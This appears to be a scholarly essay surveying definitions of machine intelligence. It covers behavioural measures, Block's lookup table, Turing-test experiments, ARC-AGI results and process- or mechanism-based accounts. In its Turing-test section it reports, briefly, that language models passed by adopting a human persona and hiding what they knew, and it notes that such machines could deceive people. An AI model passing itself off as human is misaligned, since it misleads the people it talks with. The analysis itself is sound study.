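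The dependence on a reference machine is more troubling. The same environment may need a short program on one computer and a longer one on another. If the two complexities in the toy example were swapped, the agent that always presses left would score 0.031 and the one that alternates 0.083, reversing their ranking. Switching machines adds at most the length of a translator from one machine's language to the other's. That extra length hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 20-bit translator could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of a million or more.

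Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. The toy example partly supports this, because the agent that learns comes first with either set of weights. However, there is no agreed way to choose the simplest machine. Hutter and Jan Leike later showed, in 2015, that a badly chosen machine can make almost any computable policy look nearly optimal, and they concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

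Other critics object to the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence is ill-posed unless it specifies the distribution of tasks, because no measure of generality is independent of that choice. These objections weaken the hope of a single objective scale much more than they weaken the behavioural approach, since someone could choose weights that suit a purpose, publish them, and still look only at what the agent does.

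### A lookup table with the same policy

The agent's policy is the only fact about it that enters the formula, so a lookup table with the same policy as a person gets the same score. Legg and Hutter discuss Block's machine and reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. An agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, which is the ability they set out to define.

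We cannot exclude the table just because it is finite and some environments in E go on forever. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, so the reward left after round n approaches zero as n grows. A long enough table can therefore score arbitrarily close to the agent it copies, even if it acts randomly after its last entry.

A definition of intelligence could also take into account the resources a system uses. Several definitions that Legg and Hutter survey require an intelligent system to cope with limited time or memory, and David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed adding to the Turing test a requirement that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject. Legg and Hutter reject such conditions. They argue that a limit on resources is unnecessary in a definition if resources are always limited in practice, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of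 computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

The rat example shows that when two systems both plainly think, the more efficient one isn't more intelligent for that reason, but it doesn't show that a system with no reasoning would be just as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's position also has an odd result. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, considers every computable environment it might be in and every possible future, then picks the action with the best expected outcome. No computer could run it, and Newell and Simon thought intelligence consisted largely in avoiding this kind of exhaustive search.

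Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, try to exclude lookup tables without opening the box. They want a definition that anyone could test from inputs and outputs alone, so that nobody can dismiss a machine by saying "that's not how humans think". They also hold that a table of the best response to every input shows skill without intelligence, because intelligence combines knowledge, reasoning and learning. Their formula adds up several quantities, each with an adjustable weight:

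- how closely the system's internal model of the world matches the real world;
- how close its plans bring it to its goal, divided by the time it takes to choose them;
- how much its model, its planning and its speed improve with new experience.

The internal model is a problem for a black-box definition. If the formula refers to a real structure inside the system, someone has to look inside to find it. If it refers to whatever model would best explain the system's outputs, as Dennett might suggest, then Block's machine has a very good one. Requiring learning does not exclude Block's machine either. A table with one response per input cannot learn, but Block's has a separate reply for every conversation history, so it behaves as if it remembered what you told it. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they have not described how to measure the quantities in their formula.

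Coelho Mollo can avoid the objection most easily. He expects an operational characterisation to fail in some contrived cases, but he thinks it is still worth having if it works for real systems and realistic future ones. The laws of nature rule out Block's machine, so it is irrelevant to his purpose. However, he no longer says what intelligence is. A behaviourist who wants a true definition has to either accept that Block's machine would be intelligent, as Legg and Hutter in effect do, or add a condition on the process, as François Chollet does with a measure that counts the experience a system needs to acquire a skill.

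### Why behaviour might be enough

The simplest argument that defenders of these proposals share, whatever formula they prefer, is that behaviour can be observed. Researchers can watch an octopus open a jar without knowing how its brain works, and they can give the same puzzle to a child or a robot. But somebody still has to decide which behaviour counts. Legg and Hutter warn that a program made of separate tricks for each type of IQ question could get a respectable score and be useless for anything else. The tester assumes that no human taking the test is built like that. A behaviourist can deal with such a program by testing it on other things, but the example shows that a good test for one kind of system can be a bad test for another.

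A second argument is that machines affect people through their behaviour. A patient wants the correct diagnosis, and a company that replaces its staff with software cares whether the work gets done. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. A machine that can do so might take over people's jobs or deceive them, whatever happens inside it. Critics can reply that this should be called "capability" and that "intelligence" means something else. Legg and Hutter, writing about understanding, answer that they do not know how to define a property that makes no measurable difference. This answer works best against someone who cannot say what the extra property is. Block has at least a partial reply, since he can describe two processes that differ.

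The third argument is that people judged one another intelligent for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about brains. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, yet he could recognise a clever student. If intelligence were a matter of mechanism, it seems that he could not have known what he meant by calling the student clever.

But people also recognised gold long before they knew about atomic numbers, which now define it. Judging people by their behaviour may work so well because people are alike inside. Someone who hears a stranger explain a joke assumes that the stranger could also plan a journey, since people who can do one can usually do the other. The same inference is riskier for a machine, which may have acquired the first ability in a way that doesn't help with the second. A behaviourist can accept this and ask for more evidence from machines than from people.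 The historical argument therefore supports using behaviour as evidence of intelligence more strongly than it supports defining intelligence by behaviour.

### What behavioural standards imply about current AI

Language models have already succeeded by Turing's standard. Jones and Bergen had each interrogator chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and decide which was the person. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked ELIZA in 23%, so they were not simply guessing.

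Both models had instructions to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without this persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and Llama 38%. On a definition based on capacities, the persona made neither model more intelligent and only affected which of their abilities they used. GPT-4o, a far more capable program than ELIZA, won just 21% without a persona.

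The interrogators mostly did not test intelligence either. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know, so a model has to hide its knowledge to pass. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems*, note that many people consider the Turing test a test of humanness rather than intelligence, and these results support that view. The experiment shows that the models can imitate people in a short chat. It is much weaker evidence that they could reply sensibly to any sequence of messages, as Block's improved definition requires.

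A broader case appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer yes. (This is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not Joseph Chen.) They do not rely on one decisive test. As Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, they consider three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when judging one another:

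- The first tier is the Turing-test level, with basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two. They do not require the third, because few humans reach it and nobody concludes that other humans lack general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence.

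The mathematical results of autumn 2026, including several hundred from OpenAI and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, strengthen their case. Anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour has to count such work as evidence for the third tier, at least in mathematics. The results are less decisive for Coelho Mollo or for Legg and Hutter, who would also want to know how the same systems handle a broken boiler or an unfamiliar game.

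Some critics of Chen and colleagues reject the behavioural standard, while others think that current AI fails it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus do both in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as decisive and neglect the mechanisms behind it. But they also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores mechanisms, as the original standard for general intelligence. Their best evidence is also behavioural. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin, while the models still answered confidently. A definition that covers confidence as well as verdicts would account for this difference without examining mechanisms.

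Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They played down earlier AI proofs partly because some of the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. That objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, although Alpöge's months of work on it fit their point about human help. OpenAI's single-prompt results fit that point badly, since people supplied little beyond the problem. The complaint that models are unreliable outside familiar tests is harder to dismiss, because success in mathematics does not show that a model can identify a dubious news report.

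In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether. He argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that language models work by statistically optimising their predictions of the next token. He thinks this explains what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. In his view, anyone claiming that a machine is intelligent would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

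If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons, Vannacci's reasoning would suggest that people had never been intelligent either. "Predicting the next token" describes what a model's training rewards but leaves open which computations the model learned. Researchers had to run careful experiments to find even the attention heads that complete an ABA pattern. Vannacci's argument would be stronger if he named a particular computation that language models use and explained why it cannot amount to intelligence.

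Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the roles they play. But many functionalists include roles inside the system, such as the way one belief leads to another, and they can agree with Block that a lookup table has no mind. Chen and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that, in systems people can build, enough varied and difficult behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question Chen and colleagues ask more than their answer, objecting that they switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing.

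Anyone who judges intelligence by behaviour also has to specify which system they are judging. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model plus a "harness", a program that repeatedly calls the model, runs its tools and keeps track of what has happened. A model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the model alone retains nothing from a conversation after it ends and is hardly adaptive in Coelho Mollo's sense. With a harness that saves notes and feeds them back, the combined system can behave differently next week because of a mistake it made today. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models lack persistent goals, but a harness can keep a goal in a file and include it in the model's input at every step. If the best way to predict the combined system is to assume that it wants to finish the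 job, then by Dennett's standard it has that goal, even though the model alone may not.

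## Definitions that combine behaviour with conditions on the process

If an AI agent and a person fix the same software bug, a definition based only on the repaired software has to treat them alike. Some researchers want to ask more of the agent without requiring it to think exactly as the person does, so they keep a requirement on behaviour and add a condition on how that behaviour is produced. The condition may concern the course of the work, the size of the system, or its prior training.

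### Between the same answers and the same algorithm

Zenon Pylyshyn, who criticised neural networks with Fodor in 1988, had defined the two ends of the scale in 1984. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same basic operations. For example, two machines might both work out 6 × 4 by adding four sixes, but one can add in a single step while the other has to count up one at a time. They give the same answer and, loosely described, use the same method, but they are not strongly equivalent because their basic operations differ.

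Pylyshyn's standard suits models of human thought, where a difference in algorithm is a fault in the model. As a condition for intelligence, it would exclude Block's Martians. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, reject it for AI on similar grounds, arguing that a transformer is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and does not need to. But they think weak equivalence is too low a standard. They say that the Turing test checks only for weak equivalence, and that Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices, achieves that at most.

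Richardson and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate standard, under which two systems match to the extent that they share seven general features of how they solve a problem. They call this "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence". Pylyshyn's terms are older and better known, so "process equivalence" is a less confusing name for the new standard.

Behind it is the idea that intelligence consists in attempting, failing and revising, and that the finished product is only a trace of this activity. A published proof, for instance, leaves out the approaches that failed. The seven features are aspects of one cycle, in which a solver tries something, meets resistance, sees the problem differently and tries again. Richardson and colleagues find the cycle in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site and even in slime moulds. They also rate nine kinds of AI system on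 each feature. These are their ratings for the coding agents of 2026:

| Feature | What it involves | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and learning from the failures | Carry it out |
| Temporal extension | Returning to a problem on other occasions and reworking earlier attempts | Only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Noticing that a question is badly posed, and not settling on an answer too soon | Only display it |
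| Feedback with the medium | Letting the material, such as a proof or a canvas, change the course of the work | Carry it out |
| Value-laden framing | Judging which problems and moves are worthwhile | Neither |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering other people's challenges | Neither |
| Formative dimension | Becoming a different practitioner through the work | Only display it |

A system "displays" a feature if its output makes the feature seem present when it is not. For example, several copies of a language model can debate a question, which looks like accountability to others. But in the usual debate between similar agents, they change their answers mainly by conforming to one another, and the discussion adds little beyond what a majority vote would achieve.

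All nine kinds of system carry out trial and revision, although reasoning models without tools do so only on tasks that require intermediate steps. Seven also respond to feedback from their material. None has any of the other five features. Systems that automate scientific research come closest to framing a problem, because they rank hypotheses, but a person sets their objective and the criteria are fixed in advance. The ratings are judgements based on earlier studies, and Richardson and colleagues have not yet run the tests they propose.

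### Scoring a person and an agent

They call these tests process audits. The examiner gives a person and an agent the same task, then scores the person's think-aloud transcript and the agent's log of its steps on the same scale. To score engagement with uncertainty, the examiner sets a problem that lacks necessary information but is worded as if it had one answer. For example, the problem might be "Five items, some of them pens and the rest notebooks, cost £12. How much is a notebook?" The examiner checks whether the solver notices the gap, considers other readings of the problem, and avoids giving a confident answer.

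A person who says "that depends on what a pen costs" and tries out a few prices would score well. An agent ought to score equally well if its log shows that it tried several prices and concluded that the question has no single answer. An agent that divides 12 by 5 and reports £2.40 would score badly.

An agent might also ask the user what a pen costs. Richardson and colleagues count this as mere display, because the agent passes its uncertainty to the user instead of continuing to work with it. But their examples of the feature in people include saying "I'm not sure yet" and looking for more information before deciding. An examiner who applied the same standard to both would have to give the agent credit for asking, or deny credit to people who ask and then wait.

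Memory raises the same difficulty. Temporal extension counts only if the solver itself carries its earlier work forward, so a file of notes does not qualify. The proposed test removes the solver's record of the previous session, then brings the solver back to the problem. An agent whose harness saves notes would probably fail, even though the notes let it avoid repeating last week's mistake. But the animal examples of temporal extension include trails that ants build up over time, and these are just as external to the solver as a file of notes.

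Richardson and colleagues object that looking up notes only adds to what a solver can retrieve, whereas real development changes how it approaches the next problem. But a note to check the units before calculating will also change how the solver approaches every physics problem. Whether this counts as development depends on whether the note is part of the solver, which cannot be determined from any record of behaviour.

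### Whether the seven features describe a mechanism

Richardson and colleagues chose features that an observer can detect in behaviour, which lets them compare people with machines. This makes it doubtful that the features describe a mechanism. A trajectory, the record of what a system did in one environment, contains much more than the final answer, but it is still a record of behaviour. Block's programmers could store a think-aloud transcript for every problem, including false starts and second thoughts. A lookup machine that printed the matching transcript would do as well on the pen problem as the person it imitated.

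The definition is meant to exclude a lookup table, since the cycle of trial and revision occurs when a system works a problem out "rather than looking up a stored answer". The system has to produce failed attempts and use them to shape the result. This is a claim about causes inside the system, though it describes them only in broad outline. Examiners can test it by inserting new information into an agent's work halfway through. If the agent still gives the answer it would have given anyway, the work did not determine the answer. A large enough table could also store an entry for every interruption, but nobody can build one, so these tests are reasonable evidence of a process even though they measure only behaviour.

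A more serious worry is that the features may correlate only loosely with intelligence. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher by going through a fuller process. Newell and Simon's equation solver, which never takes a wrong turn, would score nothing for trial and revision. Somebody who saw at once that the mutilated chessboard has too few squares of one colour would score lower on that feature than somebody who tried fifty arrangements first. In people, such insight often comes from years of earlier trial and error, so an examiner who scored a single task could miss much of what made the solver intelligent.

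### Outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, puts the condition on the size of the system. Its "intelligence density" is

I = log₂ N / C

C is the length in bits of the system's description, including its program and any stored data. N is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one hardly shortens the shortest program that produces the other, whose length is that output's Kolmogorov complexity. This condition excludes a random-number generator that computes each number from the one before.

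Multiplication shows how the ratio works. One system stores the product of every pair of numbers from 1 to 9, at about 7 bits each. Another stores the same table and adds about 100 bits of rules for doing long multiplication by splitting numbers into digits and carrying.

| System | Outputs (N) | log₂ N | Size in bits (C) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table up to 9 × 9 | 81 | 6.3 | 567 | 0.011 |
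| Table up to 99 × 99 | 9,801 | 13.3 | 137,000 | 0.0001 |
| Algorithm, 10-digit numbers | about 10^20 | 66 | 667 | 0.1 |
| Algorithm, 100-digit numbers | about 10^200 | 664 | 667 | 1.0 |

The counts are rough because some products repeat, as with 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. The smaller table contains only 36 different products, but correcting for this lowers its density only to 0.009. The table's density falls as the table grows, while the algorithm's rises with every extra digit. In Choi's terms, a system "memorizes" if its description grows with the number of its outputs, and "knows" a domain if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs increases without limit.

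Choi also calculates the density of a lookup machine for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The machine needs 10^400 entries of about 1,300 bits each, so C is about 10^403 bits. Dividing the logarithm of N, about 1,300, by C gives a density of about 10^−400. A compact program that gave the same replies would have a far higher density, so the definition depends on more than behaviour.

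Under this definition, a circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width does not count as knowing addition, because doubling the width takes roughly twice as many components and the density stays the same. A short program for addition does count, even though it and the circuit give identical answers to every sum that fits the circuit.

Choi cares more about how the density changes with size than about its value at any one size. This emphasis is necessary because large language models have very low densities. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has a C of 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if all 10^400 possible 100-word replies were independent, its density would be less than 10^−10, more than ten billion times lower than that of the multiplication algorithm on 100-digit numbers. Choi explains that brains and language models are large because they cover many domains and store shortcuts to save time. That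 is a good reason not to use the density to rank a language model against a pocket calculator, but ranking systems is one of the main things people want from a measure of intelligence.

### A program that copies its input

The definition has more trouble with a program that prints whatever the user types. If such a program is 100 bits long and receives 200 digits, as many as the multiplication algorithm receives for two 100-digit numbers, it has 10^200 possible outputs and a density of 6.6, compared with 1.0 for the algorithm. Nearly all long strings of digits lack any pattern or connection with one another, so the outputs are independent. The density grows without limit as the inputs get longer. By Choi's definition, the program therefore counts as knowing its domain.

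According to an earlier version of the paper, one thing that would refute the definition is a system whose density increases without limit although nobody would call it intelligent. Choi did not know of any such system, but the copying program looks like one. The April 2026 version does not reply to this case, and its nearest discussion concerns whether outputs are correct. Requiring correct outputs would exclude a copying program that was asked to multiply numbers, but not one whose task is to copy, since that program never makes a mistake.

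Choi could accept that the program knows how to copy but argue that this knowledge is trivial. In that case, knowing a domain may involve no intelligence, and the definition needs a separate way to tell which domains matter.

Another option, counting only the information that a system adds to its input, fails because the input and the program are enough to reproduce the output, so a program can never add more information than its own length. The multiplication algorithm would add at most about 667 bits however long the numbers were, and its density would stop growing. To distinguish multiplying from copying, the definition would have to measure something other than information, such as the work needed to get from the input to the output.

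### Skill, and what it cost to acquire

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how hard it was to generalise from them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on his idea, explains that these adjustments are needed because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Block's lookup machine is the extreme case, since its programmers supplied all of its skill and it never acquires any more.

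Under Chollet's definition, roughly, a system scores higher on a task the further the task goes beyond what the system was prepared for, and lower the more prior knowledge and experience it needed. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a board game equally well, one after a hundred practice games and the other after a million. The first program scores higher, even if both would now make the same move in every position.

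Chollet's definition depends on a system's history, which is distinct from both its present behaviour and its present mechanism. A behaviourist could compare two programs by teaching them a new game and counting how many rounds each one needs, since learning is also behaviour and Legg and Hutter's measure already rewards agents that learn. But if both learn the game in ten rounds, and somebody had secretly trained one of them on a thousand similar games, their later behaviour need not reveal the difference. Looking inside them might not reveal it either, because different courses of training could in principle produce the same weights.

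*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue replying to Chollet, questions whether his definition matches what people mean by intelligence. One speaker has always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other doubts that the everyday notion "reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency", but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

In Chollet's favour, people do discount a high IQ score when they find out that the child had practised the questions. They have good reason to, because the score is then weak evidence of how the child would do on other questions. The history matters here as evidence of what the child can do. But if two systems would behave alike in every future situation, including when they are taught something new, a difference in their histories is not evidence of any difference in what they can do. It is then hard to see why the one with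 the longer training should count as less intelligent now. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger as advice about testing than as an account of what intelligence is.

### Where the ARC tests stand

The ARC tests are meant to control for a system's history by using puzzles that are new to it and need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to another grid. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

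AI can do this too, or very nearly. In the foundation's 2026 competition, whose results it published on 4 December, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the Grand Prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best score a year earlier was 24.03%. Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize with a system that scored 91.25% offline (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a special harness.

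Scores depend heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company turned on the same two functions.

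The score discussed in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) belongs to the model and the harness together, so Chollet's measure has to apply to the pair. The title goes too far in crediting only the harness. A harness that stores a model's reasoning helps only if that reasoning is useful, and a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also struggle with these games.

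GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The number of actions is close to what Chollet wants to measure, because each action is a piece of experience. ARC Prize adds that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

Counting an agent's actions during a game leaves out everything that happened before the game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Its designers trained no weights on the test games. During a game, the agent tests a hypothesis with a few actions, then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. But it runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model that had learned from far more text than anyone could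 read in a lifetime. For each test, one of the selected entries also used weights that the designers had refined by reinforcement learning.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. GPT-6 Astra already matches it on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 if only the experience gained during a game counts, but it may be far behind if its training counts too. A fair comparison would then also have to include what people inherit from evolution and learn in childhood, and nobody knows how to express that in the same units.

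### What one has to know beyond inputs and outputs

The three proposals need different extra facts, and some of these facts are much easier to obtain than others.

| Proposal | Extra facts needed | Can anyone know them? |
|---|---|---|
| Richardson and colleagues | Whether earlier steps shaped the result, and what counts as part of the solver | Partly, by interfering with the steps or removing the notes |
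| Choi | The size of the system and the independence of its outputs | The size of a computer program, yes; independence only approximately |
| Chollet | Prior knowledge and all relevant experience | Only with full training records, and hardly at all for people |

The size of a program, C, seems the easiest quantity to find, since a computer reports it for any file. The definition needs this stored size rather than the length of the program's shortest description. McDermott's imagined compiler can produce a complete lookup table from a fairly short program, so the compiler and that program together describe the table. If C were the length of the shortest description, the table would have nearly the same density as the program, and the measure would no longer detect memorising.

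A brain has no file size. Choi notes that counting its roughly 10^14 synapses, its roughly 10^10 neurons or its atoms would give a different density each time. The reply is that the task determines the right level, much as chemists deal in atoms and nuclear physicists in protons. This is the problem of grain again, but here it affects only the value of the density, not whether the density keeps growing.

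Whether it keeps growing can only be extrapolated, because a language model with a fixed input limit can receive only finitely many inputs. Choi treats the infinite domain as a convenient idealisation. Nobody has yet estimated the number of independent outputs for a large model, and no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly.

Knowing a system's size is still very useful. Shieber argued that a long conversation rules out memorising because the universe is too small to hold the table. If examiners know that a system fits on a single disk, they can rule out a complete table after a much shorter conversation, without Choi's formula or any view about what intelligence is.

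An outside examiner may not have access to the steps that a process audit needs to check. ARC Prize calls the reasoning preserved by GPT-6 Astra's better harness "opaque", so an examiner could see the model's moves in its 99.9% run but could not read all the reasoning behind them. Also, only the company that trained the model can say what was in its training data.

With animals, different facts are easy to obtain. Researchers who raise an octopus in a tank can film every attempt it makes to open a jar and record every jar it encounters, but they cannot say how much of its skill it inherited or how many bits it would take to describe the octopus.

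## The objection that mechanisms are tied to what they are made of

A mechanism definition has to specify which process makes a system intelligent, and every process takes place in some particular body. Brock sees this as an advantage because it means the mechanism is "limited to the physical realization of the acting agent". Critics object that people, octopuses and computers might be equally intelligent despite having very different bodies.

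### Barack and Jaegle's argument

The most explicit version of this criticism comes from Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, who define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They take a mechanism to consist of entities and activities whose causal organisation produces some phenomenon. In a bicycle, for example, the entities include pedals, a chain and wheels, the activities include pushing and turning, and the chain organises them by joining the pedals to the back wheel. The argument has five steps:

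1. What makes something one mechanism rather than another is its entities, its activities and their causal organisation.
2. Therefore, systems with different causal organisations have different mechanisms.
3. If intelligence were a mechanism, these systems would have different intelligences.
4. But systems with different causal organisations can be equally intelligent.
5. Therefore, intelligence is not a mechanism.

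Barack and Jaegle support the fourth step with examples. People can be equally intelligent even though their brains differ, sometimes dramatically. An animal and a human have different brains but may be equally intelligent at a particular task. Artificial neural networks differ from both kinds of brain and may also be intelligent.

The third step moves too quickly. Petrol and diesel engines ignite their fuel in different ways, but both are internal combustion engines, and engineers define that category by how the engines work. Intelligence could also be a broad category of mechanism with many varieties. Barack and Jaegle consider a reply like this, on which a system is intelligent if it fits a "mechanism sketch", a description that leaves out some of the details. They give three answers:

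- A sketch is not a mechanism, and if it leaves out enough detail, it may say no more than that the system is disposed to perform tasks.
- Systems that behave with similar intelligence may fit different sketches, which brings the original problem back.
- Intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, so a sketch of the agent alone leaves out part of what is intelligent. A sketch that covered the context as well would have to fit so many different arrangements that no single one is likely to work.

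Every definition leaves out details, so the objection that a sketch is not a mechanism is weak. "Internal combustion engine", for example, does not specify the number of cylinders. The warning that a sketch could become empty is more serious. Whether intelligent systems fit different sketches is a question for research, and the possibility alone does not refute anyone's position. The answer about context depends on Barack and Jaegle's own thesis, which a defender of mechanism definitions can reject.

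### Changing the material and changing the algorithm

A physical mechanism depends on what it is made of, but the same algorithm can run on different materials. A laptop sorts a list by changing electrical charges on a chip, while a clerk might sort it by moving numbered cards around a desk. These are different mechanisms by Barack and Jaegle's criteria, because their parts and activities have almost nothing in common. But if both split the list, sort the halves and merge them, they use the same algorithm, mergesort, so a definition that required mergesort would include both.

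Turing pointed out that Babbage's engine used no electricity. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, concludes more generally that computation does not depend on any particular material, since all digital computers are in a basic sense equivalent. Something physical still has to do the computing, and the material affects its speed and capacity. Speed matters if intelligence requires answers in good time. A clerk with cards could in principle run a chess program, but would not produce the first move within the opponent's lifetime.

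Brock's soft robotic hand is a harder case. It turns a cube because its fingers give way and spring back, so a hand made of steel rods would not work the same way, however good its program. But another springy material could probably replace the silicone, so the mechanism depends on a physical property that many substances share. Brock's account therefore depends more on physical materials than Newell and Simon's does, but it does not require intelligence to be made of living tissue. Brock also advises engineers to learn from biology without copying its particular solutions.

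However, the same objection applies to definitions that require a particular algorithm. Quicksort and mergesort can run on the same laptop, but a definition that required mergesort would exclude quicksort, just as one that required neurons would exclude silicon. Barack and Jaegle could therefore restate their argument with "algorithm" in place of "mechanism".

The argument would need better examples, though, because two people's brains can look different under a scanner and still run the same algorithms, much as two laptops of different makes can. It needs systems that are equally intelligent but process information in different ways, like Block's Martians. Real cases probably exist, since one child may work out 99 × 7 by long multiplication and another by taking 7 from 700. But nobody knows whether the children's deeper processes also differ, or whether both use the same ones to find and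 apply their methods.

### How much detail to require

A defender of mechanism definitions therefore faces a dilemma about grain, the amount of detail in the description of the mechanism. A very detailed description excludes other minds. In the extreme case, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A complete description of your brain would fit nobody else, and because your brain keeps changing, it would not fit you tomorrow either.

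A very abstract description may turn into a description of behaviour. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows how this can happen with finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of internal states and a table that gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input. For example, one automaton might output 0 whatever number it receives, while another does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. They behave the same way, but their calculations are very different.

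By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output relation also implement a common, simpler automaton with that relation. In this example, that common automaton just outputs 0. If a system's intelligence depended only on the simplest automaton that can produce its behaviour, any two systems that behave alike would be equally intelligent. The definition would then be behavioural, even though it is stated in terms of automata.

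Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, doubts that anyone can find the right level between these extremes. He writes that some details of how a brain works must be essential to having a mind and others inessential, but that there is no way of knowing which are which. He imagines discovering that nine friends of forty years are artificial. Three work quite differently from us inside, three have the same neural functions in synthetic materials, and three match us down to the molecules. Harnad thinks it would be wrong to take away the civil rights of any of them.

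Harnad asks which systems have minds, in the sense of having experiences, and no experiment can settle that. Intelligence is easier to study, because researchers can change one detail of a system and see whether it can still do its tasks. But this method finds only the details that affect behaviour. Defining intelligence by mechanism also requires deciding whether differences that leave behaviour unchanged matter, such as the difference between a person and Block's lookup machine, and the method can't help with that.

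### An intermediate grain, a family, or a list of exclusions

A sketch of a mechanism can be abstract enough to cover different algorithms and still describe how they work. For example, "divide the list, sort the parts and put them together" describes both quicksort and mergesort, but not a program that tries every ordering or one that looks up the answer in a table. This example does not show, however, that intelligence has a suitable sketch.

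One non-arbitrary way to choose the grain is to pick the description that best predicts what a system will do in new situations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The task is to judge whether two pairs of things are alike, meaning that both contain matching items or both contain different ones. For example, a pair of diamonds is like a pair of smiling faces, and a diamond with a circle is like a smile with a frown.

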